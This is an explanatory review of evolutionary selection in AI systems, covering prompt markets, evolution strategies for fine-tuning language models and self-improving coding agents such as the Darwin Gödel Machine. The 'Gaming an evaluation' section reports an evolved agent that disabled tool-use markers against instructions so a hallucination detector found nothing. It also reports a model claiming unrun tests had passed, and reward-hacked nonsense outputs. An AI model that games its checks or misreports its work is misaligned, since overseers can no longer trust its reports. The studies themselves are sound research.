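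The rules imply that an agent had to avoid losing money to survive in the long run. This meant answering at least 80 per cent of the problems correctly in the accuracy market and writing no more than 100 tokens per answer in the token market. At the start, the average agent was far from meeting either standard and lost more than 200 units a round.

The researchers ran each market ten times, along with a neutral version without payments or bankruptcies:

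| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Token market | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The two markets produced opposite kinds of agent from the same starting prompt. Successful prompts in the accuracy market told the model to work step by step and check its calculations. Those in the token market told it to be "a silent calculator" and show no reasoning. By the last round, agents in the token market answered wrongly nine times out of ten.

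The change came from which prompts the experiment copied, not from any agent's plan. Pilgrim and colleagues gave the agents no information about the payments or the threat of bankruptcy, no feedback and no memory of earlier rounds. They also gave the model that rewrote the prompts no information about the market. Examining any one agent for bad intentions would therefore have revealed nothing.

### The neutral control

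The neutral version tests whether rewriting alone could have changed the agents. In each round, two randomly chosen agents were replaced with rewritten copies of agents also chosen at random. Prompts still varied and were still inherited, but an agent's performance didn't affect whether it was copied.

Even so, accuracy rose from 38 to 67 per cent. The rise was not statistically significant after the authors corrected for making twelve comparisons (p = 0.117), though it was before the correction (p = 0.039). They say they can't rule out a bias in the rewriting with only ten runs. A language model that rewrites a prompt may tend to add instructions such as "show your working", which help with arithmetic whether or not anyone selects for them. This tendency belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation.

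The control therefore reduces how much of the improvement can be credited to the accuracy market. Accuracy there rose by 57 percentage points but ended only 27 points above the neutral version. This comparison is rough because the neutral version replaced two agents per round and the accuracy market replaced only 0.74 on average, so any bias in the rewriting had more chances to affect the neutral version. The rise in token use in the accuracy market was not clearly different from the neutral result.

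The evidence from the token market is stronger. Accuracy and token use both fell there, while the neutral version drifted the other way, so a bias in the rewriting can't explain the result. Selection also narrowed the agents' ancestry. In eight of the ten token-market runs, all the agents in the final population descended from a single founder, which happened in none of the neutral runs. Because of this shared ancestry, the paper treats each run, not each agent, as one piece of evidence.

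Earlier work on evolving language models lacked such a control. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents played a donation game for ten generations. After each generation, the half that earned the most survived and passed on advice to new agents. Cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet but decreased among those built on GPT-4o. The design could not separate the effect of selection from the effect of how each model tended to write new strategies.

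### Why accuracy fell when nobody priced it

The token market penalized only long answers, but accuracy also fell because agents that used more tokens tended to be more accurate. Across the 1,751 agents in the experiment, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82, and it was about as strong in the neutral version as in the markets. This is probably because a language model does hard arithmetic better when it writes out the steps. The researchers had turned off the model's separate thinking mode, so working through a problem meant writing more tokens in the answer.

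A formula shows how selection on one trait moves another. Suppose that copying depends only on token use t, that relative fitness changes by β for each extra token, and that offspring resemble their parents exactly. The average accuracy a then changes by

Δā = β × Cov(t, a)

For example, suppose four agents use 100, 200, 400 and 500 tokens and answer correctly 10, 30, 70 and 90 per cent of the time. The two that use the fewest tokens leave two copies each, and the others leave none. Relative fitness falls by 0.006 for each extra token (the slope of the best-fitting line), and the covariance between tokens and accuracy is 5,000. Multiplying the two, as the formula does, gives a fall in average accuracy of 30 percentage points. Counting the copies gives the same result, a drop from 50 to 20 per cent, even though selection does not depend directly on accuracy.

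The size of the side effect depends on the covariance, which in turn depends on the model and its tools. An agent with a calculator could probably be both brief and correct, so the same market might do little harm. Developers can measure such a link in advance if they think to look for it. Pilgrim and colleagues chose arithmetic because they already knew about this link, but they warn that others may be harder to anticipate.

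They compare the useless but cheap agents to the selfish AI that Hendrycks predicted. The agents fit his broad definition, since what helped them spread served their customers badly, but they give little support to his fear of AI that seeks power. A prompt that tells a model to answer quickly doesn't help it gain influence or resist shutdown.

### How close this is to a real market

Pilgrim and colleagues acknowledge that their design is "akin to an evolutionary algorithm with an economic fitness function". They wrote the payment rules in advance, and their program copied prompts from the five most profitable agents. The experiment is therefore close to the breeder scenario of Müller and colleagues. It shows how selection for a written objective can change a trait that the objective leaves out, but not what selection would do if nobody had set an objective.

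After a pilot experiment, the researchers adjusted the rewriting instruction, the number of agents and the number of rounds. They used one model and one kind of task, and their agents could not trade, communicate or set prices. These choices made it easier to identify what caused the changes, but they make the speed of the changes a poor guide to how fast agents would evolve in a real economy.

The token market's most artificial feature is that agents earned the full price for wrong answers. A firm that relied on an arithmetic service would probably notice that nine answers in ten were wrong and stop paying. Pilgrim and colleagues accept that poor agents are less likely to succeed where customers check the work, but note that in some fields checking is impossible or people don't bother. They suggest testing markets that charge agents for both mistakes and tokens. If the fine for a mistake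 were small enough, an agent could still earn more by giving short, wrong answers than by working the problem out.

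## Random mutation of weights compared with gradient descent

Pilgrim and colleagues mutated prompts without changing their model's weights. Bejjani and colleagues mutated weights, but only in small networks. Gradient descent calculates a separate correction for each of the billions of weights in a large language model. A random mutation changes all the weights without these corrections, so researchers generally doubted that mutation could train a model of that size.

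### The odds against a random change

If a mutation moves a model's d weights one unit in a random direction, the part of the move that lies along the gradient is typically about 1/√d. The move has d perpendicular components, one of them along the gradient, and by Pythagoras's theorem their squares add up to 1. Every direction is equally likely, so each square averages 1/d. With 100 weights, a typical mutation moves a tenth of a unit along the gradient, and half the time it goes the wrong way. With seven billion weights, it moves about 1/84,000 of a unit along the gradient and almost the whole unit at right angles to it.

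Ronald Fisher described a similar problem for organisms. In his geometric model, an organism is a point in a space of d traits, at a distance z from the best possible point. A mutation moves it a distance r in a random direction and helps only if it ends up closer to the best point. If θ is the angle between the mutation and the direction of the best point, the new squared distance is z² − 2zr cos θ + r². The mutation therefore helps when cos θ is greater than r/2z. When d is large, cos θ follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1/√d, which gives

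P(mutation helps) = 1 − Φ(r√d / 2z)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Suppose each mutation covers a tenth of the distance to the best point, so that r/z is 0.1. With 100 traits, about 31 per cent of mutations help. With 1,000, about 6 per cent do, and with 10,000, only about 3 in 10 million.

Smaller mutations are more likely to help, with the chance approaching one half as r shrinks, but each success brings less progress. By a rough calculation from the same model, a population that tries one mutation at a time and keeps only the helpful ones needs at least 3.4 trials per trait to halve its distance from the best point. For a neural network with seven billion weights, that is about 24 billion trials, each of which requires running the network on a set of problems. The gradient in this model points directly toward the best point, so gradient descent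 could get there in one step of the right length.

This calculation assumes that every trait matters equally. If only 100 directions in the space of weights affected a model's score, mutations in all the others would have no effect on it. With large enough mutations, halving the distance would then take about 340 trials, however many weights the model had. The case against random mutation therefore depends on how many directions affect the score rather than on the number of weights.

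### High peaks and wide peaks

Many dimensions also make it harder for a population to stay at a peak it has already reached. In Harris's formula for a population that keeps mutating around a peak, the bracket is raised to the power d/2, so the small losses from each dimension compound. If d is 100 and the typical mutation is a tenth as wide as the peak, ν is 0.01. Each dimension then reduces the population's growth rate by only about 5 per cent, but a hundred such reductions leave it at 0.7 per cent of the rate at the summit.

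On a peak ten times as wide, the same population would grow at 61 per cent of the summit rate, so it would outgrow the population on the narrow peak even if the wide peak were only a fiftieth as high. This advantage of wide peaks over higher, narrower ones is called survival of the flattest. It is mild in two dimensions, but in a hundred dimensions it can outweigh almost any difference in height.

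For small mutations, the formula is close to e^(−dσ/2s), where d is the number of dimensions, σ is the size of the mutations and s is the width of the peak. If the number of dimensions doubles, the mutations must be half as large to keep the same growth. However, the formula assumes that every copy mutates, and engineers can avoid the loss by keeping an unaltered copy of their best model.

### Perturb, score and average

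According to *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026), the original evolution strategy from the 1960s compared one parent with one offspring and kept the better of the two. Modern versions combine information from a population of variants, so they don't depend on a single lucky mutation.

Each round starts from the current weights θ. The program draws N lists of random numbers, ε₁ to ε_N, with one number for each weight. It multiplies each list by a small number σ and adds it to θ, which produces N variants. It runs every variant on the same problems and records a reward R for each. It then converts the rewards to z-scores, Z, by subtracting the average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. Finally, it moves the original weights by a weighted average of the random lists and deletes the variants:

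θ ← θ + (α/N) Σ Z_i ε_i

The number α sets the step size. Each step moves the weights towards variants with above-average rewards and away from those with below-average rewards.

The small network used earlier to illustrate gradient descent, with inputs of 1 and 2 and a correct answer of 5, shows why this works. With both weights at 0, the slopes of its loss were −10 and −20. Suppose nobody can calculate these slopes, but someone can test four variants:

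| Change to θ₁ | Change to θ₂ | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | +0.1 | 0.3 | 22.09 |
| +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 26.01 |
| −0.1 | +0.1 | 0.1 | 24.01 |
| −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.3 | 28.09 |

The two variants with a higher θ₁ have an average loss of 24.05, and the two with a lower θ₁ have an average loss of 26.05. The loss falls by 2 over a distance of 0.2, which gives a slope of −10. Grouped by θ₂ instead, the average loss is 23.05 for the higher value and 27.05 for the lower, which gives a slope of −20. Both slopes are exactly right, even though every variant changed both weights at once.

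In general, a small perturbation changes the reward by about σ times a sum over all the weights, where each weight's slope is multiplied by its random number. Multiplying the reward by one weight's random number and averaging over many variants leaves only the contribution of that weight's slope, because the random numbers for different weights are unrelated and their products average to zero. Four balanced variants were enough to cancel these products for two weights. With billions of weights and a few dozen variants, the products don't cancel completely, so the estimate is very noisy.

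The average also works when the score itself has no useful gradient. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, give the exact relation for unnormalised rewards:

∇J(θ) = E[ε R(θ + σε)] / σ

Here J(θ) is the average reward of all the variants around θ, not the reward of θ itself. This average can have a slope even where the reward of θ is flat. Suppose a model passes a test only if one of its weights is above 1, and the weight is now 0.9. A tiny change to the weight doesn't affect the result, so the gradient of the model's own reward is zero. But if the variants' weights are normally distributed around 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 16 per cent of the variants pass, and moving the centre to 0.95 would raise this to 31 per cent.

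### Mutation as noisy gradient descent

A simpler procedure mutates a single network and uses the effect on its loss to decide whether to keep the change. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) proved in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* that the procedure amounts to gradient descent with added random noise as the mutations become very small. Averaging over many separate runs removes the noise, leaving gradient descent on the loss. In simulations, they also observed the correspondence with mutations of ordinary size, in both shallow and deep networks.

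This is because a very small mutation changes the loss only through its component along the gradient. Selection favours mutations that reduce the loss but does not act on their components perpendicular to the gradient, which vary between runs and cancel on average.

Averaged over thousands of runs, random mutation with selection can follow the gradient of the loss, but this does not make it efficient. A developer wants one trained model, and in a single run the random movement away from the gradient direction grows with the number of weights. Mutation and selection also depend on the loss to follow its gradient, because the loss determines which mutations survive.

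### From games to language models

In 2017, Tim Salimans and colleagues used evolution strategies to train neural networks on control tasks and games. Their results were comparable to those of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out actions or answers and gradient descent makes the rewarded ones more likely. That year, Felipe Such and colleagues trained networks with up to about four million weights using a genetic algorithm that relied on mutation alone.

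These networks were tiny by today's standards, and researchers thought evolving them required large populations. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) say in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* that Salimans's team used 10,000 variants per round, but Sarkar and colleagues give 1,440 as the team's largest population. If populations had to grow with the number of weights, a model with billions of weights would be far too large to train this way.

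Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned seven language models by random mutation, with only 30 variants per round. Fine-tuning adjusts a model already trained on large amounts of text for a particular task, in this case Countdown, in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The researchers compared random mutation with PPO and GRPO, two widely used forms of reinforcement learning, and gave every method the same number of evaluations.

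| Model (billions of weights) | Before fine-tuning | Best reinforcement learning result | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (0.5) | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 (1.5) | 0.7% | 14.8% | 37.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 (3) | 10.0% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7) | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.2 (1) | 0.4% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.2 (3) | 3.2% | 39.4% | 51.6% |
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

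Evolution strategies outperformed reinforcement learning on every model, using the same settings throughout, even though the researchers had searched for good settings for each reinforcement learning run. In most cases they needed less than a fifth as many evaluations to match reinforcement learning. They also used less memory, because they never ran backpropagation, the calculation that works backwards through a network to find the slope for every weight. To save more memory, the program stored only the number that started each random sequence and generated the list again when needed.

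However, unlike gradient descent on a smooth loss, reinforcement learning also has to estimate its gradient from samples, because a reward for a right or wrong answer has no gradient that backpropagation could calculate. Reinforcement learning introduces randomness each time the model chooses a token, while evolution strategies introduce it once, in the weights, and each variant then answers deterministically. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this makes the estimates from evolution strategies steadier. The experiment shows that random perturbations can compete with another noisy method on one arithmetic puzzle, but not that they can compete with gradient descent where the exact gradient is available.

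### Why thirty variants can be enough

With 30 variants and seven billion weights, almost all of each update is noise. Dailey and colleagues calculate that, if the reward changes linearly with the weights and the scores are exact, the update moves an average distance α along the gradient and about α√((d − 1)/N) at right angles to it, where d is the number of weights and N is the number of variants. The model therefore moves about 15,000 times as far sideways as it does along the gradient.

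*Hyper-ES* (2026) concludes from similar geometry that applying evolution strategies directly to large language models is "ineffective and unstable", and recommends searching a much smaller space that contains the directions relevant to the task. But movement in other directions matters only if it lowers the reward, and the experiments suggest that after pretraining (the first long stage of training on general text), such movement often lowers the reward very little.

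Dailey and colleagues fine-tuned the seven-billion-weight Qwen model on small Sudoku puzzles and on Countdown. They used 30 variants per round and scored each on the same 800 problems. At first, many variants scored higher than their parent. Partway through training, nearly all scored lower, yet the parent kept improving.

An invented example with the settings from these experiments (σ = 0.001 and α = 0.0005) shows how this can happen. Suppose the parent scores 80 points. Every variant loses about 10 points because it is so far from the parent, and gains or loses about 1 point depending on whether its perturbation points partly up or partly down the gradient. Most variants then score between 69 and 71. Subtracting the average score removes the shared loss, and the remaining differences show which perturbations point partly up the gradient.

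The update combines the 30 perturbations into a step about an eleventh as long as any one of them, because their sideways parts partly cancel. The penalty for moving sideways grows with the square of the distance, so it falls from 10 points to less than 0.1. The uphill part of the update still gains as much as half a point, so the parent improves even though none of its offspring did.

Smaller perturbations produced more variants that beat their parent, but the parent learned more slowly. At that scale, irregularities in the scores hid the differences between good and bad directions. Following only the best of the 30 perturbations, shortened to the length of a normal update, worked less well than following the weighted average.

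The explanation for the small population lies in the curvature of the reward, meaning how fast it falls away as the weights move. If the matrix Q records this curvature, the penalty for noise in each update is

α² tr(Q) / 2N

where tr(Q) is the sum of the curvatures over all directions. The number of weights doesn't appear separately. Adding a billion weights that don't affect the score would make the model wander further, but would add nothing to tr(Q) or to the population needed. Once N is large enough to make the penalty small, extra variants bring little benefit. In the Sudoku experiment, the gain per update levelled off at about 30.

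A measure called effective rank estimates how many directions matter:

r_eff = tr(Q)² / tr(Q²)

A model with the same curvature in 100 directions and none in the others would have an effective rank of 100, whether it had a thousand weights or seven billion. Evolution strategies can work even when the effective rank is not tiny. In Dailey and colleagues' model, if the slope contributes little to the spread of scores, the average variant at the best perturbation size scores √r_eff/2 standard deviations below its parent. With an effective rank of 100, that would be five standard deviations, so all 30 variants would be worse than their parent in almost every round.

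Earlier evidence also suggested that models have a low effective dimension after pretraining. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found that fine-tuning common pretrained models in a space with few dimensions worked about as well as fine-tuning in the full space of weights. They used this to explain why gradient descent could adapt models with hundreds of millions of weights using only hundreds or thousands of examples. The same property would help random search, because it would need to find few directions.

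The reward also affects how many variants training needs. According to *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), a single pair of opposite perturbations can be enough when the score measures how much probability a model gives to the correct text, while right-or-wrong scores often seem to need about 30 variants. The paper attributes failures with very small populations to the conversion of scores to z-scores. With only two variants, the z-scores are always +1 and −1, so an accidental difference of 0.01 points moves the weights as far as a real difference of 10.

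### Guessing around a pretrained model

If many small changes to a pretrained model's weights are useful, a developer might not need to update the weights repeatedly. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) tested a method that makes up to 5,000 randomly perturbed copies of a model, scores them once and keeps the best 50. All 50 then answer each new question, and the method returns the most common answer.

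Random guessing of weights mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies for the same amount of training computation, on models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights and tasks in mathematics, programming, writing and chemistry. On a cluster of 200 processors, guessing took 3.2 minutes to produce a seven-billion-weight model that solved 70 per cent of Countdown problems. However, the comparison favours guessing because it used a vote over 50 answers, while the models trained by reinforcement learning answered only once. When those models also voted over 50 answers, their accuracy on Countdown rose to about 79 per cent.

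Gan and Isola define solution density as the chance that randomly perturbing a model's weights raises its score by at least a chosen margin. In the Qwen 2.5 family, this density rose steadily with model size. Perturbations that helped most with one task tended to hurt performance on others. Gan and Isola concluded that the weights of large pretrained models lie in a "thicket" of specialists, weight settings that do well on particular tasks, so a random search soon finds one.

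Some of these specialists had learned little more than how to format an answer. On a set of school mathematics problems, guessing and voting raised the accuracy of a model with three billion weights to 86.7 per cent. Of this, 19.0 percentage points came from problems that the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and 12.3 points came from problems it had got wrong. Much of GRPO's improvement also came from formatting, so some of the apparent rapid learning in this field may be learning to satisfy a strict answer checker.

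In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced the gains without changing the model's weights, and questioned whether the gains depended on nearby weights at all. They altered only the model's logits, the scores from which it chooses the next token, by giving each variant a fixed random preference for some tokens over others. They then selected and combined the variants in the same way.

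On a set of 500 harder mathematics problems, this raised the score of a seven-billion-weight model from 63.3 to 81.3 per cent. Perturbing all the weights, with the same number of variants, raised it to 74.7 per cent. With 5,000 variants each, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each did significantly better in three. A single model made by averaging the weights of many variants scored 62.0 per cent on the same 500 problems, slightly worse than the original.

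The benefit therefore seems to come largely from producing varied answers, discarding bad variants and voting. Dufour and colleagues accept that useful specialists may still exist near the pretrained weights, but the gains no longer prove it. Their objection applies less directly to evolution strategies, which update one set of weights over many rounds and end with a single model that answers without a vote.

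### Learning from scratch

Gan and Isola's method barely improved networks without pretraining, whatever their size. It also failed to improve a version of GPT-2 with 0.1 billion weights, and its gains grew quickly only from about 1.5 billion weights. In a smaller experiment, they trained networks to continue curves such as waves and straight lines. Random changes to an untrained network hardly affected its predictions. After pretraining on many kinds of curve, similar changes produced many plausible continuations, including some that fitted a new line well, which gave selection useful variation to act on.

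Small populations can still train some networks from random starting weights. Dailey and colleagues used 16 variants per round to train one such network, with 60,000 weights, to recognise handwritten digits. Here too, the parent improved even though its variants did worse than it did for nearly all of training. But recognising digits is much easier than learning language.

Sarkar and colleagues needed far larger populations for language. Using a separate random number for every weight of every variant takes a lot of memory and time, so their method, EGGROLL, builds each perturbation by multiplying a column of random numbers by a row of them. A block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights then needs 8,192 random numbers instead of about 16.8 million. Adding up many of these perturbations can still change the block in complicated ways. The method made training about a hundred times faster for billion-weight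 models with large populations.

They used it to train a small language model from scratch to predict text one character at a time. The model's weights were whole numbers between fixed limits, which suits random perturbation better than gradient descent, which relies on small adjustments. They tried populations from 2 to 1,048,576. The largest reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte, where lower is better, and a population of two did much worse. They also trained a Transformer, the usual design for language models, by gradient descent. It had the same number of layers and width, used the same amount of data per step, and reached 3.58.

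Random perturbation achieved the better score but took about 180 times as many processor hours as gradient descent, even at this small scale. The two models also had different designs, and the Transformer was trained with plain gradient descent rather than the improved versions developers usually use. The result shows that random perturbation can train a language model without pretraining, and that it might be worthwhile when computing power is plentiful but data is scarce.

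The same method did better in fine-tuning. With equal hardware and time, it raised a 1.5-billion-weight model to 35 per cent on Countdown, compared with 23 per cent for GRPO. It also raised a 14-billion-weight model from 13 to 30 per cent on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, using 32 processors for 12 hours. The team could not compare the second result with gradient-based training because GRPO needed too much memory to run on a model of that size.

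Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, found that in a simplified model, the perturbations that take less computation add only 0.098 per cent to the sampling noise for a block 4,096 weights wide. They also tested each random direction once instead of twice. This version did better than the original in 11 of 14 fine-tuning comparisons with models of up to 14 billion weights, and never significantly worse. These perturbations reduce the computation needed for each variant, but training from scratch still needs very large populations.

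### Dropping the gradient but keeping the score

All these methods need a score, even though they don't need backpropagation. Someone wrote a formula or test to determine which answers were right, and the program applied it to every variant. The methods therefore use assigned fitness and are not examples of evolution without a set objective. Bejjani and colleagues' networks came closer, because nobody scored them.

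Evolution strategies also differ from natural selection in how they use their variants. In Qiu and colleagues' method, the program takes a weighted average of all 30 variants and then deletes them, so none survives or leaves copies. Even the worst variant contributes, because its low score pushes the weights in the direction opposite to its mutation. An organism that dies without offspring has no such influence on the next generation's genes.

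Evolution strategies still use a score, so any flaws in the score remain. In another experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained a seven-billion-weight model to give short answers and rewarded only the length. If the shortest correct answer was "Red", any reply of three characters earned the full reward. Models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols, unless the researchers added a strong enough penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour. Models trained with evolution strategies did not do this, even without the penalty, and their behaviour changed less at similar rewards.

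Qiu and colleagues think this is because evolution strategies raise the average reward across a range of nearby weights. A trick that works only at precise weight values scores badly when those values are randomly perturbed, much as a narrow peak loses its population in Harris's model. This explanation is still a hypothesis, and the experiment covered one model and one simple reward, with four runs per setting. Averaging also doesn't protect against a trick that survives perturbation. If a wide range of weights produced wrong answers that the test accepted, their average reward would be high, and evolution strategies would move towards them.

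## Variation and selection in systems that improve themselves

Evolution strategies change a model's weights at random and use a score to judge the results. Since 2025, researchers have also built systems in which language models examine an AI agent's program, decide what to improve and write a new version. Most of these systems change the code around the model, not its weights. That code determines the model's tools, its memory and how it checks its work.

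Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* describes an idealized program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite will help. Nobody can prove this for most changes to a real AI system. A new testing tool, for example, may help one model and hinder another. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaced the proof with a test. The researchers let coding agents produce modified versions of themselves, measured how many programming problems each version solved, and kept every version that still worked.

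### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The system started with one agent, a small Python program built around Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent had one tool for running commands and another for editing files, which could only overwrite whole files. Over 80 cycles, the system produced 80 new agents and archived the working ones.

Each cycle begins with the choice of a parent. If agent i solves a fraction α_i of the test problems and already has n_i working children, its weight is

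w_i = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α_i − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n_i)

An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The first factor favours high scores, and the second favours agents with few children. An archive of three agents might look like this:

| Agent | Problems solved | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 37.5% |
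| B | 30% | 0 | 0.119 | 44.7% |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 17.8% |

Agent B is more likely than A to become the next parent, although it solves fewer problems, because A already has four children.

OpenAI's o1 model then reads the parent's code, the record of a problem that the parent failed to solve, and the hidden tests for that problem. It picks one general improvement and describes it as a job for a software engineer. The parent does the job on a copy of its own code, and the edited copy becomes its child. Since this job is a programming task, Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at producing children.

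The system tests the child on SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from software projects. It starts with 10 problems, adds 50 if the child can still edit code, and adds another 140 for the strongest agents. A child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. Only 51 per cent of the children met this standard, even though the changes were planned.

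The best agent solved 50 per cent of the SWE-bench problems, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of problems in several programming languages, the score rose from 14 to 38 per cent on the 50 problems used for selection, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full set. The first agent did about equally well on both sets, so the best agent's higher score on the 50 problems is probably partly luck, since picking the best of many agents favours those that happened to do well on the problems used for selection.

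Many of the improvements were ordinary engineering. One agent, from which many later agents descended, replaced the crude editing tool with one that changes a single exact passage. Others added ways to view selected lines of a file, or to make several attempts at a problem and have a model choose the best. The lineage of the best SWE-bench agent included two agents that scored lower than their parents.

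### What is random and what is directed

Chance affects which parent is drawn and the language models' output, which varies even for the same request. It also affects test results, since an agent may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. The changes are directed variation, because the o1 model bases each proposal on an observed failure, whereas the mutations in Tierra flipped bits regardless of the effect.

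Zhang and colleagues kept fixed the formula for choosing parents, the rules of the archive, the test problems and the models' weights. The agents could rewrite themselves but not the process that selected them. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a later system called Hyperagents also makes the procedure for modifying agents editable.

The process also differs from natural selection in that the archive never deletes a working agent, so no lineage dies out, and an agent's chance of reproducing falls each time it has a working child. How many children an agent has therefore depends on both its score and a deliberate policy of spreading reproduction across agents.

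### Removing parts of the system

Zhang and colleagues tested which parts of the system mattered by removing or changing them:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (selection problems) |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Best scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent writes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

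The version without an archive had almost no selection on the score, because each working child replaced its parent however badly it performed. Variation was still directed, since a capable model studied the failures before proposing changes, but the best agent was barely better than the first on SWE-bench and no better on Polyglot. A bad change also had lasting effects, because the agent it damaged had to write the next change.

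Always creating new agents from the best scorer worked much better, and also giving weaker agents a chance of being chosen worked better still. Most of the improvement in these experiments therefore depended on selection, even though language models designed the changes.

Much of the system's improvement was possible without self-modification. When the first agent wrote all the changes, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system. However, this version's gains tapered off early, and 32.5 per cent of its child agents worked, a smaller share than in the full system.

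The comparison is not perfectly fair, because the full system used far more computing than the other two versions over the same number of cycles. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, while the run without self-modification and the run without the archive cost about $10,000 each. The result is at least repeatable on Polyglot, where three full runs averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

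The improvements carried over to other models, though unevenly. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19.0 per cent of the SWE-bench problems and the evolved agent solved 59.5 per cent, but on Polyglot they scored 35.6 and 36.8 per cent. Changing the model raised the Polyglot score more than evolution had over 80 cycles, since the evolved agent reached only 30.7 per cent with its original model, o3-mini.

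### Gaming an evaluation

The agent mentioned earlier, which removed its developers' markers and scored highly without behaving as intended, came from a separate experiment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes claimed that it had run tests and that they had passed, although it had not used any tool. Zhang and colleagues asked the system to evolve agents that did this less often.

The agents' code was set up to insert special markers whenever a tool really ran, so a marker in the model's own text meant the model was imitating a tool call. An agent could score up to 2 points on each of three problems, but it could earn the second point only if the first check found no invented tool use.

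One agent averaged 1.67 without cheating, for example by deleting invented results from the model's output. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two changes in its lineage. It had stopped recording tool use with the markers, despite an instruction not to change them, so the detector found nothing. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and they report that such cheating was more common when the agents could see the code.

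This failure occurred because the agent could edit some of the tools used to measure it, and the system rewarded the result. It did not require a long struggle for survival or any interest in self-preservation. A check that runs outside the agent's code would have closed this particular loophole.

### Evolving programs for outside problems

In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025), a language model alters programs, an evaluator scores them, and the system builds on the higher-scoring ones. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) credits AlphaEvolve with discoveries in scheduling, chip design and matrix multiplication.

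The programs that AlphaEvolve evolves solve problems outside the system. A better schedule, for example, is not used to search for the next one, so AlphaEvolve can make many discoveries without improving its own search. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, by contrast, the coding agent being tested is also the mutation operator.

Having one agent both solve problems and modify its own code works well only if the two tasks call for the same abilities. An agent might solve many problems because it makes ten attempts at each, yet be bad at improving its code.

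### Judging an agent by its descendants

In *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025), Wang and colleagues found that an agent's own benchmark score did not reliably predict how good its descendants would be. They therefore scored each agent by the performance of its clade, the biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants.

Suppose agent A solves 30 of 60 problems and its two children solve 24 and 21. Agent B solves only 27, but its two children solve 33 and 36. Pooling each parent's results with its children's gives 42 per cent for A's family and 53 per cent for B's. Selection based only on the parents' scores would favour A, while selection based on the pooled scores would favour B.

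This resembles Harris's lineage exponent, which also measures a program by what its descendants become. Harris's exponent describes the infinite future, whereas Wang and colleagues have to estimate an agent's promise from the few descendants it has so far. They prove that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value would be enough to imitate the decisions of Schmidhuber's ideal machine. However, a new agent has no descendants, so a practical system has to use some of its resources to find out whether the agent should get more.

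Reported scores have risen quickly. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists 56.7 per cent for the Huxley–Gödel Machine on 60 SWE-bench problems, and 78.3 per cent for a 2026 system by Liu and colleagues. These systems ran on different language models, so the scores don't show how much of the rise came from better evolutionary methods. A fair comparison would give each method the same model, problems and budget.

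Other designs rely less on a population. In the Self-Improving Coding Agent (2025), as *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes it, the best agent so far edits the code. Live-SWE-agent changes its own tools while working on a problem, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). A single agent that adapts this way is more like an animal learning during its lifetime than a population under selection.

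### Two loops in AIDE²

Programming problems test research ability only indirectly. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested it more directly. Their system, AIDE², from the company Weco AI, evolves agents that do parts of AI research, such as training a model to make more accurate predictions.

In the inner loop, an agent works on a set of research tasks. It writes a solution, sees a public score, revises the solution and continues until it has spent a fixed amount of money. It then hands in one solution per task. In the outer loop, another agent reads the results and rewrites the inner agent's code. The grade of inner agent a is

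g(a) = (1/T) Σ r_t(x_t)

where T is the number of tasks, x_t is the solution that the agent hands in for task t, and r_t is the solution's score on hidden data. The system keeps a rewrite only if its grade is higher than the best so far. The fixed budget prevents an agent from winning by spending more, and the hidden data makes it harder to win by fitting the public score.

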